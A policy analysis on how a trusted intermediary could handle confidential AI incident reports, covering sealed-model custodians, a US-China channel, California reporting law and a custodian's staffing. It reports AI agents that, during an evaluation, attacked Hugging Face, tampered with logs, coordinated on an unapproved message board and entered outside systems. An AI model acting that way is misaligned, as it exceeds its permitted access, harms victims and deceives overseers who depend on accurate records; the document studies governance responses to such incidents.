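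The model must keep nothing between uses, and the parties must be able to verify that the data goes only where they agreed. The model must also be good enough at the task and free of hidden loyalties. Shumailov and colleagues write that current technology meets each of these conditions only partly. They also call the guarantees weaker than those of cryptography, since nobody can prove that a model will answer a loosely worded question correctly.

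The researchers tested how well a model could check answers to a puzzle in which each point has one of three colours and no two connected points may share a colour. Gemini-1.5-Flash, a small model from 2024, judged proposed solutions to 1,000 random puzzles and was right 35% of the time. When it accepted a solution, it was right 83% of the time, but it recognised only 14% of the correct ones. These figures imply that about three-quarters of the solutions were correct, so a program that accepted every solution would have scored roughly twice as well. The task suits ordinary code better than language models, because a few lines of code solve the puzzle perfectly, and the researchers found that the model was better at writing such code than at checking answers itself. Newer models would certainly do much better. The parties would still need to measure how often their model errs on real incident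 reports, which would require a set of reports that somebody had already read and judged.

A discloser may also try to manipulate the model through the wording of its report. If the parties use an open model, which anyone can download, a dishonest participant can test wordings privately until one works. A company's private model would make this harder, but the parties could not fully check what is running, and the company may be one of the frontier developers whose incidents the model would judge.

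Limiting the output to "YES" or "NO" protects the inputs only if the parties also limit the number of questions. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish among about a million ($2^{20}$) possibilities.

The proposal still needs a custodian. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that there is no established standard for who should run the environment, and suggest a neutral host that all participants trust. They argue that the host needs less trust than a traditional third party because the design limits what it can see or leak. This is true if the hardware's protections work, but in October 2025 the TEE.fail team showed that somebody in the host's position could break them cheaply.

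### Disclosure that depends on a deal

An investor cannot judge what an idea is worth until the inventor describes it, but once the investor has heard it, they can use it without paying. The economist Kenneth Arrow identified this paradox. Someone disclosing a warning faces a similar problem when the rival who would benefit most from it could also do the most harm with it.

*NDAI Agreements* (2025) proposes that each side send an AI agent to negotiate inside a trusted execution environment. The inventor's agent can tell the investor's agent everything. If they reach a deal, the program releases the agreement. If they do not, neither the inventor nor the investor learns what the agents discussed. The investor can no longer take the idea and leave, so the inventor has no reason to hold anything back. The paper calls this an "ironclad NDA", a secrecy agreement that does not need a court to enforce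 it.

The agents may make mistakes, such as paying too much or revealing something early. A spending cap for the investor's agent and a minimum price for the inventor's agent limit the damage. In the paper's mathematical model of a sale between two parties, the arrangement still works for a wide range of error sizes. This result is theoretical, and a later paper, *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026), makes clear that the guarantees hold only if the hardware and the program are secure. The agent also cannot inspect the machine it runs on, so it has to rely on the evidence it receives.

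Rival developers could use the same design for warnings. The developer's agent would give the competitor's agent a full account of the escape, and the two would agree on what the competitor's engineers needed to fix the flaw. An investor who pays for an idea shows that its agent found the inventor credible, but a free warning provides no such evidence. The competitor would have to decide whether to shut down a working system on the advice of a program, without the details its agent saw.

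### False inputs, new cases and mistakes

None of these methods can verify that an input is true. If developer B enters 0 incidents instead of 5, the servers add up its shares correctly and publish a total of 4. Even the checks against active attackers would not catch this, because they only test whether participants follow the procedure. Designers often state that they assume accurate inputs. *Reduce to the Max* (2011), which proposes a fast way to add up private network data, assumes that some participants may conspire to learn others' secrets but that none will supply incorrect data.

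If a developer's test machines signed their logs automatically, a program could check that nobody had altered them later. It could not detect a machine the developer had left off the list or an incident that nobody logged. An AI model could detect contradictions within an account, but if it were limited to the parties' own submissions, it could not obtain outside evidence like the genuine letters the IAEA used to expose the Niger forgeries.

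The parties also have to agree on the program's rules before a case arises. CERT/CC's staff could decide, when they receive a report, whether an escaped AI agent counts as an attacker. If the program's designers never considered that question, the program will apply a rule meant for something else. A language model could handle an unfamiliar report better, but the parties restrict its prompt and answers so that it cannot do anything they did not expect. Shumailov and colleagues allow that the trusted party might need limited authority to decide which questions to run. This would bring back a person with discretion, though one who sees less than an ordinary custodian.

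Secrecy makes it hard to find out why an answer is wrong. Suppose a regulator uses the password check on 1,000 companies, of which 100 store passwords unsafely. If the model catches 90% of the unsafe ones and wrongly accuses 5% of the rest, it raises 135 alarms, and 45 of them, a third, are false. An innocent company will ask for the evidence to be reviewed, but the system has already erased its memory. If ShareSat gave a low probability of collision and the satellites collided anyway, the operators would have to show each other the orbits to find out whether the calculation or the data was at fault.

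The parties could keep encrypted copies of the inputs and give an arbitrator the power to open them in a dispute. They would then have to choose the arbitrator, protect the copies, and decide who pays a satellite operator or an accused company for the damage.

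## Who receives AI incident reports now

No sealed machine collects AI incident reports for rivals today. A frontier developer may report an incident to a state emergency office or to competitors in an industry group. Under a September 2026 agreement, news of an incident may also pass directly between Washington and Beijing.

### A line between Washington and Beijing

Shortly before Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September, the United States proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). Trump and Xi accepted the idea that week. The White House fact sheet announced a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, as AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported. The Chinese foreign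 ministry described the agreement in nearly the same words but wrote "AI" where the Americans wrote "SI", short for Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) noted that the fact sheet does not define an incident.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a fuller account in a speech on 10 November. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), which drew on the Treasury's released text, reports that he described a direct channel for either nation to promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models. He also expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. On this account, each government receives the other's alerts and controls what it sends, and a company depends on its government to pass on a warning.

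Officials were due to work out the details around the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November, according to AFP's *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026). Little about the channel became public there. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), an account on the Chinese government's website, says that Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship. The account does not mention the incident channel. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* noted after the meeting that the United States had not yet published its own account.

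Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He did not say what they would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent said the same day that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That agreement covers military conduct and does not settle who responds to an alert or how much the alert must contain.

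### What would set off an alert

Experts have suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution in Washington, expected the governments to concentrate on incidents that badly hurt people or the economy, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's network and forcing the hospital to close. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 would meet some of these thresholds, but perhaps not all.

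| Trigger | Attack on Hugging Face | Accidental attack that shuts a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| An agent breaks into a website in either country | Yes | Yes |
| Serious physical or economic harm | Doubtful | Yes |
| Threat to national security | Arguable | Arguable |

Read literally, Triolo's trigger would require Washington to tell Beijing that an American company's agents had broken into an American platform. This might help China, whose own developers could face the same problem, but the United States would be reporting a purely domestic embarrassment to its main rival. A threshold based on harm would avoid this but leave near misses unreported.

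In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk a nuclear war. This was easier than reporting AI incidents because both governments owned the weapons and knew roughly what an accident with one would look like. Private companies run most advanced AI models, and when an AI agent visits a website it should not, the cause may be a fault or the visit may be the beginning of something worse.

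Bessent's description also leaves unclear which government should report an incident. In October, a group of investigators with roots in California reported that a "fleet" of agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent was seeking information from a map app. According to AFP, Tencent's AI division acknowledged "unintended web-browsing behavior" but found no deliberate targeting, and said the activity came from evaluations of other companies' models. If one of those models had been American, Beijing might still have known about the incident first, because a Chinese company was running the test. A rule that each government must report incidents involving "its" models could leave each waiting for the other to report.

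Triolo thinks both governments first need domestic rules that require major AI companies to report serious incidents, because a government cannot share information it doesn't have. Chan told AFP that Chinese labs are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation". American companies have some reason to fear this too. In the United States, the clearest legal duty to report so far comes from a state.

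### California's emergency office

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The office may send reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government. The law exempts the reports from public records requests, so journalists and competitors cannot obtain them that way.

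The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or loss of control over the model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls counts only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such deception. The agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified logs during a safety exercise, so lawyers could argue about whether the exercise was designed to elicit deception or only to test hacking skills, and about how much the incident raised the risk of catastrophe.

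The office is more like a custodian than the line between Washington and Beijing is. It receives confidential reports, and the law sets out who else may read them, but competing developers are not included. They get an annual summary, which the law requires the office to produce from 2027 with the reports combined and made anonymous. Because the law covers so few companies, the office will have trouble keeping them anonymous, and an annual summary cannot warn anyone in time to repair a flaw.

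### What companies tell each other

Competitors can warn one another through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025 it announced that its members, which by then included Amazon and Meta, had signed an agreement to share information about flaws in their models, threats such as unauthorised access, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

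The Forum's members both supply and receive the information, and their representatives sit on its board. This suits the sharing of technical details, since an engineer at one company can explain a flaw to an engineer at another who understands it. It gives a discloser less protection than CERT/CC can, because the recipients work for its competitors. Every company that signed in March 2025 was American, so the agreement offered no route to a Chinese developer. Hugging Face was not a member either, although attackers may well target both the platforms that distribute models and the companies that train them.

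A draft from August 2026 proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), with deadlines for sharing and a place for "non-controlling observers". Without deadlines, a company that shares voluntarily can keep delaying while it investigates. CERT/CC's deadlines work because it can publish when time runs out, even if the vendor objects, whereas an exchange without that power could only record that a member was late.

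Observers could make the exchange more honest even without controlling it. If the rules permit, an observer can say that a company took 60 days to report a break-in when it was allowed ten. But if the observer has promised secrecy and has no vote, the company loses little by reporting late. Accascina, a critic of the draft, objects that SAFE has no public institution. The objection is a strong one when members share an interest in silence, for example if a flaw affects all their products and news of it would alarm their customers. Unlike a club of companies, a public body would have a reason to insist on disclosure. It would also bring the problems that foreign vendors have with CERT/CC, which the US government sponsors.

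### The July attack as a test

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing for certain who was behind it. On 20 July, OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) presents OpenAI's findings.

A week passed between the end of the attack and the developer's recognition of its own agents. Faster messages alone could not have shortened that week, because OpenAI did not know it had anything to report. But Hugging Face knew that somebody had broken in. A custodian that received its account on 16 July could have asked every frontier developer, in confidence, to check for agents that had been active on the platform. Most would have had nothing to report, but OpenAI might have looked sooner. None of the arrangements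 described here clearly covers such a request. An alert from Washington to Beijing would have had to wait until OpenAI's discovery on 20 July, and California's 15-day reporting period, which starts at discovery, would have ended on 4 August.

Two outside groups later examined what had happened and published reports on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI. They were METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), METR reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they mainly wanted to understand how the evaluation scored them and were less interested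 in stealing the answers.

Nobody could have reached these findings from Hugging Face's information alone, so OpenAI presumably showed the investigators records that it would not have given a competitor. METR and Redwood thus did part of a custodian's work by assessing confidential material and releasing conclusions that outsiders had more reason to believe than a company's account of its own failure. Their access mattered more than usual because the agents had tampered with logs, so readers could not assume that the company's first reconstruction was right.

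But the investigators studied one incident after it had become public, and they reported to everyone. A custodian has a standing mandate, so a discloser knows in advance what will happen to its secrets, and the custodian can tell a single competitor about a flaw without informing the public. The investigators' reports also came 37 days after OpenAI had identified its agents, which is a reasonable time for studying 70,000 messages but far too long for a warning. The next developer in OpenAI's position could also refuse them access.

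### Direct or through someone else?

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, has provisionally recommended a direct channel with no third party, citing speed, the small number of parties and expertise. Speed is the strongest of these reasons. If AI agents from one country are inside another country's power grid, the victim needs to know within minutes whose they are and how to shut them off. A custodian that checks the report first adds delay when delay does the most harm. The IAEA needed 27 days to reject the Niger documents, and METR and Redwood spent longer on the July attack.

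Limiting the number of parties reduces the chance of a leak, but it protects the discloser less than it seems to, because in a direct exchange one of the two parties is the rival from whom the discloser most wants to keep the details. This is a minor problem for a message such as "these agents are ours, and here are the addresses they use", but a serious one if the message must also explain how the developer confines its agents and why the confinement failed.

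Expertise is also a problem for both an intermediary and a direct channel. An intermediary would have to hire or borrow most of its experts from the disclosers. Bessent, who has spoken for the American side on the direct channel, runs the Treasury, and Triolo thought the channel would need dedicated technical staff. Until both governments appoint such staff, the officials at each end could have to ask someone else what a message means.

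Critics of direct lines point out that governments refuse to use them as a form of protest. In August 2022 China cancelled talks between military commanders after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Governments could do the same with an AI channel that two presidents created at a summit. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, and NDTV reported that China's commerce ministry was threatening countermeasures. Protecting powers offer some support for using a go-between, since the Swiss line carried messages between Washington and Tehran for decades while the two governments had no diplomatic relations.

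A direct line also does little to reassure either side. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites Christopher LaRoche, a researcher who considered in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists what would happen if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He called a hotline "a step in the right direction", but thought it unclear how either government would assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

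Invented numbers show why a government's own denial may do little to reassure a rival. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 30% chance that an intrusion is deliberate. Washington would always call an accident an accident, but it would also call a deliberate attack an accident 90% of the time. After hearing the denial, Beijing should still put the chance of a deliberate attack at about 28%. If an independent examiner who sees the AI agents' records clears 90% of real accidents and 20% of deliberate attacks, its finding that the intrusion was an accident should lower the chance to about 9%. The examiner's finding is more informative only because the examiner is less likely to clear an attack, so the improvement disappears if Beijing believes that Washington chose the examiner or controls what it sees.

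Some researchers have therefore called for a body outside government and industry. Companies might also tell it things they will not tell a regulator, as pilots do with NASA. Its political prospects are poor, at least as an international institution. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, welcomed dialogue with China in September but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. He also rejected any "globalist scheme of control". A body that only held reports would not control anyone's models, but one that could demand reports would probably face this objection.

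The two sides of this argument are partly talking about different messages. A government that has lost control of an agent should tell the victim directly, because the victim can start blocking addresses before anyone has verified the story. The evidence that the intrusion was an accident takes longer to examine and reveals more about the developer. A third party could examine that evidence, which a hotline cannot do. A rival that knows an examination will follow also has less reason to retaliate after the first message.

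## The mandate, staff and safeguards an AI intermediary would need

A third party that examined the evidence after an AI incident would need written rules, staff who understand the evidence, and some reason for both sides to trust it. No such body exists. The design below is based on existing custodians of sensitive information, and most of its features have a serious alternative.

### Who may report, and what

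The body would take reports from anyone with first-hand knowledge, including developers and their employees, governments, software vendors and victims. A mandate limited to developers would bring in fewer mistaken or malicious reports, but others sometimes learn of an incident first. Hugging Face knew about the July break-in before OpenAI did. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026), which uses ten cases to test rules for raising AI incidents to the international level, describes a group of incidents linked to Russian military intelligence, which had seeded chatbots' training data with propaganda from more than 280 websites. Intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors uncovered the incidents, which had not been detected from the AI systems' own records.

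The body would also accept reports of near misses, including those in testing. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from a research centre on AI governance, reports that California officials said the Hugging Face attack fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the European Union, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation or oblige developers to share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

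A duty to report every near miss needs a definition that engineers can apply quickly. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that a developer write a "national security case" before releasing a system, arguing claim by claim that it poses no such threat. Any event that weakens a claim then counts as an incident. For example, if one claim is that agents cannot leave their test environment, an escape counts even if it harms nobody. However, the developer writes the claims, and if they are vague, few events will count as incidents. The proposal also covers only systems already released to the public, so it would have missed the July agents. A simpler trigger for the custodian would be any escape from a test environment or any unauthorised access by an agent.

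The body should not collect model weights or patient records, because it does not need them and could leak them if it had them. Whether to accept anonymous reports is harder to decide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would give its monitoring body channels that are confidential and "optionally anonymous". Anonymity would help an employee who fears dismissal, but staff could not ask that person follow-up questions. A pseudonymous account of the kind CERT/CC offers is probably the better compromise.

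### What goes out, how fast, and what never does

When an intrusion is still under way, the body would pass on an emergency notice within an hour of receiving it, marked as unverified. The notice would list the affected addresses, signs for recognising the agent, and any known way to stop it. Ortega would give a developer up to 24 hours to tell its own government, which is too slow for a hospital with an agent in its network. CERT/CC usually verifies reports before it warns anyone, which guards against hoaxes. An unverified notice makes sense when the recipient can take a simple, reversible step such as blocking an address, but anything more disruptive should wait for verification. The IAEA needed 27 days to reject the Niger papers, so a 30-day limit for a verified finding seems realistic.

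The body would also need the right to send developers tracing requests after a report like Hugging Face's, and developers would have two days to say whether the agent was theirs. GovAI recommends more reliable ways of attributing agents and rules on which data developers must preserve. Without preserved logs, the body would struggle to check a developer's denial.

The body would never release an agent's prompts, the design of a developer's test environment, the content of its evaluations or the names of its staff. CERT/CC, by contrast, lets every participant in a case read the original report, which speeds up repairs. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, suggests anonymisation, aggregation and access controls, perhaps run by an AI version of the information-sharing centres that other industries have. With so few frontier developers, anonymisation and aggregation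 hide little, so the body would have to rely mainly on access controls.

Secrecy would end only if the discloser agreed, the discloser published a misleading extract from its own file, or a recipient ignored a warning and lives were at risk. In the last case, the body would publish only the warning.

The main alternative is to publish everything after a fixed delay. In October 2026 about 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body with a registry of significant security incidents that would eventually be public, according to Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). Publication would let outsiders judge the custodian's work, which they can hardly do with the ICRC until its archives open decades later. But a developer that expects its competitors to read the file would write less in it. AI moves fast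 enough, however, that a five-year-old test environment may be worth very little to a competitor, while a centrifuge design stays sensitive for decades. A five-year delay might therefore be tolerable if names are left out.

### Questions but no penalties

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) compares incident reporting in nine American industries, from dams to pharmaceuticals. It finds that one system rarely serves both learning and accountability, because a company will not volunteer its mistakes to an agency that may fine it for them. Regulators may also not want to ask for reports that could make them look bad. Wei and Heim call NASA's pilot reporting system the gold standard for voluntary reporting. They also point to the NTSB, which investigates accidents without regulating anyone. Companies join its investigations partly to see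 the evidence.

The body would follow these two. It could ask questions and examine evidence that the discloser agrees to show, but it could not fine anyone or order a change.

Ortega wants a much stronger agency. After an incident, it would get extensive access to the model, including some access to its internal workings, so it could investigate even a company that does not volunteer information. It could also require all relevant developers to improve their security. Ortega proposes this for one national government and limits it to the gravest threats, partly to spare other developers the burden. Two rival governments are unlikely to give a shared body those powers over their own companies.

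A regulator and a custodian can coexist, as the FAA and NASA do. GovAI recommends testing "safe harbor" arrangements that reward candid early reports. Only a regulator can grant safe harbor, so the custodian would give each discloser a dated receipt, and participating governments would have to agree in advance to reduce penalties for anyone who holds a receipt. Trump's AI task force said in October that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. That duty gives American developers a reason to seek leniency, but the reports go to Washington, not to victims abroad.

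### Does it need inspectors?

Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries have proposed an international agency to oversee frontier AI, according to IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*. People usually call the idea an "IAEA for AI".

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, bases the case for an IAEA-like agency for AI on computer chips. Many steps in the supply chain for advanced AI have only one to three companies, whereas each item under nuclear export controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Belfield's agency would grow out of the existing network of AI safety institutes and, like the IAEA, would both spread the technology's benefits and check compliance. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Lenta.ru that such an agency is unlikely because the spread of AI is so hard to control.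 AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* objects that the nuclear comparison inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors.

In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage supports the idea of such an agency and says it would need access to the largest data centres and the systems in them, as well as credibility with almost every party. He thinks the IAEA largely has both, and that hardly anyone doubted its main conclusions about Iran, yet Iran was bombed anyway. He also describes a "last mile" problem. Inspectors could probably keep track of the ten largest data centres, but it would be much harder to track the top thousand or to notice that a company had switched off an important safety feature. A dangerous change to an AI system might take only hours or even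 seconds. Brundage concludes that such an agency may be necessary for some purposes but would not be sufficient.

Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, emphasises enforcement, which depends on the Security Council and powerful states. In 2021 the OPCW suspended Syria's privileges, but Russia's support for Syria in the Council blocked stronger measures. Wasil still values verification, because other parties use an agency's technical findings to make decisions. He also singles out the IAEA's Incident and Emergency Centre, which spreads information and helps countries request assistance in a nuclear crisis, as a model for AI.

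Most of these difficulties apply to a body that has to show nobody is cheating, and a custodian never makes that claim. A custodian needs the credibility that Brundage describes but not the access, because disclosers bring the evidence to it. It also doesn't depend on the enforcement that Wasil finds unreliable, since a hospital that learns of an intruder in its network will want to act. It is closest to Wasil's emergency centre.

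Without inspectors, a developer's failure to file reports would be as hard to interpret as a state's failure to report to the trafficking database. Governments therefore could not use the intermediary's records to verify an arms-control agreement. Brundage's point about speed also applies, because when harm takes seconds, a warning can help only later victims.

An AI intermediary could start as a custodian and add inspectors later, which would suit Belfield's gradual approach. The IAEA already combines the two roles, but it lets states restrict the sensitive half of a trafficking report. Developers who expected inspectors to inherit their files would probably use a similar option heavily. If governments ever create an inspectorate, it should start without the custodian's files.

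### Law, seat and money

The law would have to make the body's archive inviolable, as the IAEA's is, and its staff immune from legal process. Participating governments would also have to promise to keep the body's material out of legal proceedings, including the copies they hold, which the ICRC could not protect at Guantánamo. Judges could instead decide case by case, as Judge Hunt wanted in the Simić case. He worried about innocent defendants, but that concern matters less here if courts can still obtain the developer's own logs and the victim's records. GovAI's rule on preserving data would ensure that the developer's logs exist.

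The intermediary should be based in a country that has no frontier developer of its own and, ideally, does not depend closely on a country that has several. Britain has offered itself as an "honest broker" on AI standards. But earlier in 2026 the US government asked developers to withhold unreleased models from the UK's testers, and Anthropic stopped British officials from reviewing its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. The United States reversed the request in October after British lobbying. An intermediary in London might therefore lose American reports after a single White House request, and Beijing has probably noticed the episode too.

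Relying on one funder is dangerous even if that funder has no wish to interfere. CISA, which sponsors CERT/CC, lost more than a third of its staff by the end of 2025 and is now trying to hire hundreds of replacements, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. The custodian would take no more than 10% of its budget from any one contributor and keep a year's costs in reserve. A levy on developers would be easier to collect than government dues, but the custodian would then get its money from the same developers that disclose information to it.

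### Thirty people, and where to find them

The work requires five kinds of specialist. Log specialists reconstruct what an agent did, sometimes from records that the agent has altered. Model evaluators judge whether the same system would do it again, and security engineers find the flaw it used. Lawyers decide what the mandate allows the body to release. Translators must know the technical vocabulary in both languages, because "the agent accessed the file" and "the agent changed the file" call for very different responses.

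A desk that is open at all hours needs 168 hours of work a week, or 8,736 a year. A half-hour handover at each of three daily shifts raises that to about 9,280. Someone on a 40-hour week who spends ten weeks a year on leave, holidays, illness and training works 1,680 hours:

$$\frac{9{,}280}{1{,}680} \approx 5.5$$

So one desk takes six people. Two people per shift, so that nobody opens a file alone, take twelve.

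If the twelve are log and security specialists, the evaluators, lawyers and translators can be on call. The body needs four of each so that each person is on call one week in four. Four engineers to run the secure systems and two managers bring the total to 30. At an assumed $300,000 per person, plus $3 million for premises and equipment, the body would cost $12 million a year. The 10% cap would then limit each contributor to $1.2 million a year.

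With one report a week, most night shifts would receive none, so a new body might do better to keep two people on call at home. They could send an emergency notice from there, but the full file would have to stay in the office until morning.

Two national bodies that test AI models for their own governments give an idea of what is possible. They are not custodians, but they need many of the same kinds of staff.

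| | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISSI, formerly CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | About $80 million a year, going by the American comparison | $10 million a year |
| People | Over 100 technical staff | No permanent head, after departures in 2026 |
| Access to unreleased models | From developers, interrupted in 2026 at Washington's request | Part of the US government's testing before release |
| Publication | Publishes research on AI trends | Had stopped publishing its findings by August 2026 |

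The American figures come from an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which puts the centre's budget at about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had been asked to report informally to the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* had earlier described a plan to move three senior officials there. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings, while others think that being closer to the president may bring it money. The second argument does not hold for an intermediary that keeps rivals' information, because a foreign government would stop sending reports to a body that close to the president.

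According to its website, the UK AISI's technical staff include senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so a public body can recruit from the industry. A custodian would hire from the same few companies and would need to keep recruits away from their former employer's files. That rule would leave them reading the files of its competitors, where a leak to old colleagues would do the most damage. If each of the four evaluators came from a different developer, the three eligible to work on any case would all come from rivals. The custodian would therefore need to pair each recruit with an analyst from outside the industry and require both signatures before anything leaves the building. Recruits would also have to sell their shares in AI companies.

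Hiring will be slow. In September 2026 about 250 recruits to CISA were waiting for security clearance, and they needed it from only one government. The draft treaty mentioned earlier would require both the inspected state and the state requesting the inspection to approve inspection teams. If the same rule applied to the custodian's staff and each side independently refused half of 40 qualified people, only ten would remain, too few for the paired desk. Limiting the number of refusals per side would be safer, and the long dispute over Iran's inspectors suggests counting refusals separately for each skill.

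Nationality restrictions can also block access to the evidence. In June 2026 a US directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everybody for 18 days. A custodian with international staff could lose access to a model in the middle of an examination for the same reason.

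A custodian that reran an escaped agent on its own computers to understand it might also cause another escape. The UK institute was among the organisations that announced serious failures to contain AI agents in the summer of 2026, according to LawAI (2026). The developer could instead rerun the agent on its own premises while the custodian's evaluator watched, much as the IAEA reads sensitive drawings at the plant. The evaluator would then depend on the developer to set up the test honestly.

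### Earning trust before the first serious secret

A new intermediary would start most safely with public information, since developers should not send their worst incidents to a body that has only just opened. Krawec rates an AI version of the IAEA's open-source system as highly feasible. The IAEA's system gathers news, company announcements and scientific papers twice a day, and analysts check them by hand. Such a system needs nobody's consent. Krawec gives voluntary reporting by developers a medium rating because it depends on their goodwill. The intermediary could move on to flaws that developers have already repaired, then to near misses, and finally to live incidents.

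This progression trains the staff and lets developers see how the rules work. It is weaker evidence that the staff can keep secrets than it looks, because a spy among them would not risk exposure to leak a flaw that everyone had already fixed.

Outside auditors can look for problems that good behaviour on small secrets does not reveal. Each side would choose one auditor, and together they would compare the log of who opened each file with the record of what the body released, then publish whether the two matched. Because the auditors would also see sensitive information, they would work in the building and read only a sample of the files.

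They could also submit invented reports that contain a decoy, such as the address of a server that nobody has any reason to visit. If someone connects to it, the file has leaked. Suppose the body leaks one file in ten, and a leaked decoy has a 25% chance of drawing a visit that the auditors notice. Each test then has a 2.5% chance of exposing the leak, and the chance that 40 tests expose it at least once is:

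$$1 - 0.975^{40} \approx 64\%$$

An intermediary that leaks would therefore pass a year of tests about one time in three. The tests are more useful as a deterrent, since an employee who wants to sell a file cannot know whether it is real. Only the auditors should run them, from a list sealed beforehand, because otherwise any rival caught planting false reports could claim to have been testing. The auditors should also withdraw each false report before a recipient acts on it.

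A discloser that finds its secret in a newspaper will rarely be able to prove who leaked it. When a discloser claims a breach, the body should therefore have to act first, by giving a panel its access log for the file within a week. Each side would appoint one panel member, and the two would agree on a chair. The OPCW's commission is the nearest precedent. The IAEA's experience shows that the panel must also be able to question recipients, so companies and governments would agree when joining to answer its questions. Giving each recipient a slightly different wording could identify the source of a leaked text, although not if the leaker paraphrases it. If a recipient leaked, the panel could bar it from receiving anything except emergency notices.

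### An agent in a foreign hospital

Suppose a developer in State A discovers that an agent it was testing entered the network of a hospital in State B nine days earlier. The agent used a flaw in the hospital's remote-access software, read staff rosters and equipment settings, and may still be running. A milder case occurred in 2026. Australia's prime minister confirmed in September that an OpenAI agent had accessed non-public files on the country's Medicare statistics portal, according to Biometric Update. A government review found that the agent had not reached sensitive personal data.

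The developer sends the custodian the agent's addresses and account details, its activity logs, and a description of the flaw. It also sends the agent's task and written reasoning, the layout of the test environment, and an account of why nobody noticed for nine days. The pair on duty phone the developer to confirm that the report is genuine, and then the releases begin.

| Information | State B's cyber team and the hospital | Software vendor | Public |
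|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's addresses and how to stop it | Within an hour | No | No |
| Name of the developer and of State A | Within an hour | No | Only if the developer agrees |
| What the agent read or changed | Within a day | No | No |
| The flaw | A workaround within a day, details with the fix | Full details within a day | With the fix, or after 45 days |
| Whether the intrusion was an accident | Within 30 days | No | Conclusion only, if both states agree |
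| Task, reasoning, test environment, staff names | Locked | Locked | Locked, with all but the names released after five years |

State B learns the developer's name because it has to decide whether it is under attack, and knowing only that an AI agent from abroad was involved would not be enough. The developer would not stay anonymous for long anyway, since the addresses lead to an account. The vendor learns about the flaw but not the hospital's name, and it does not need to know that an AI found the flaw.

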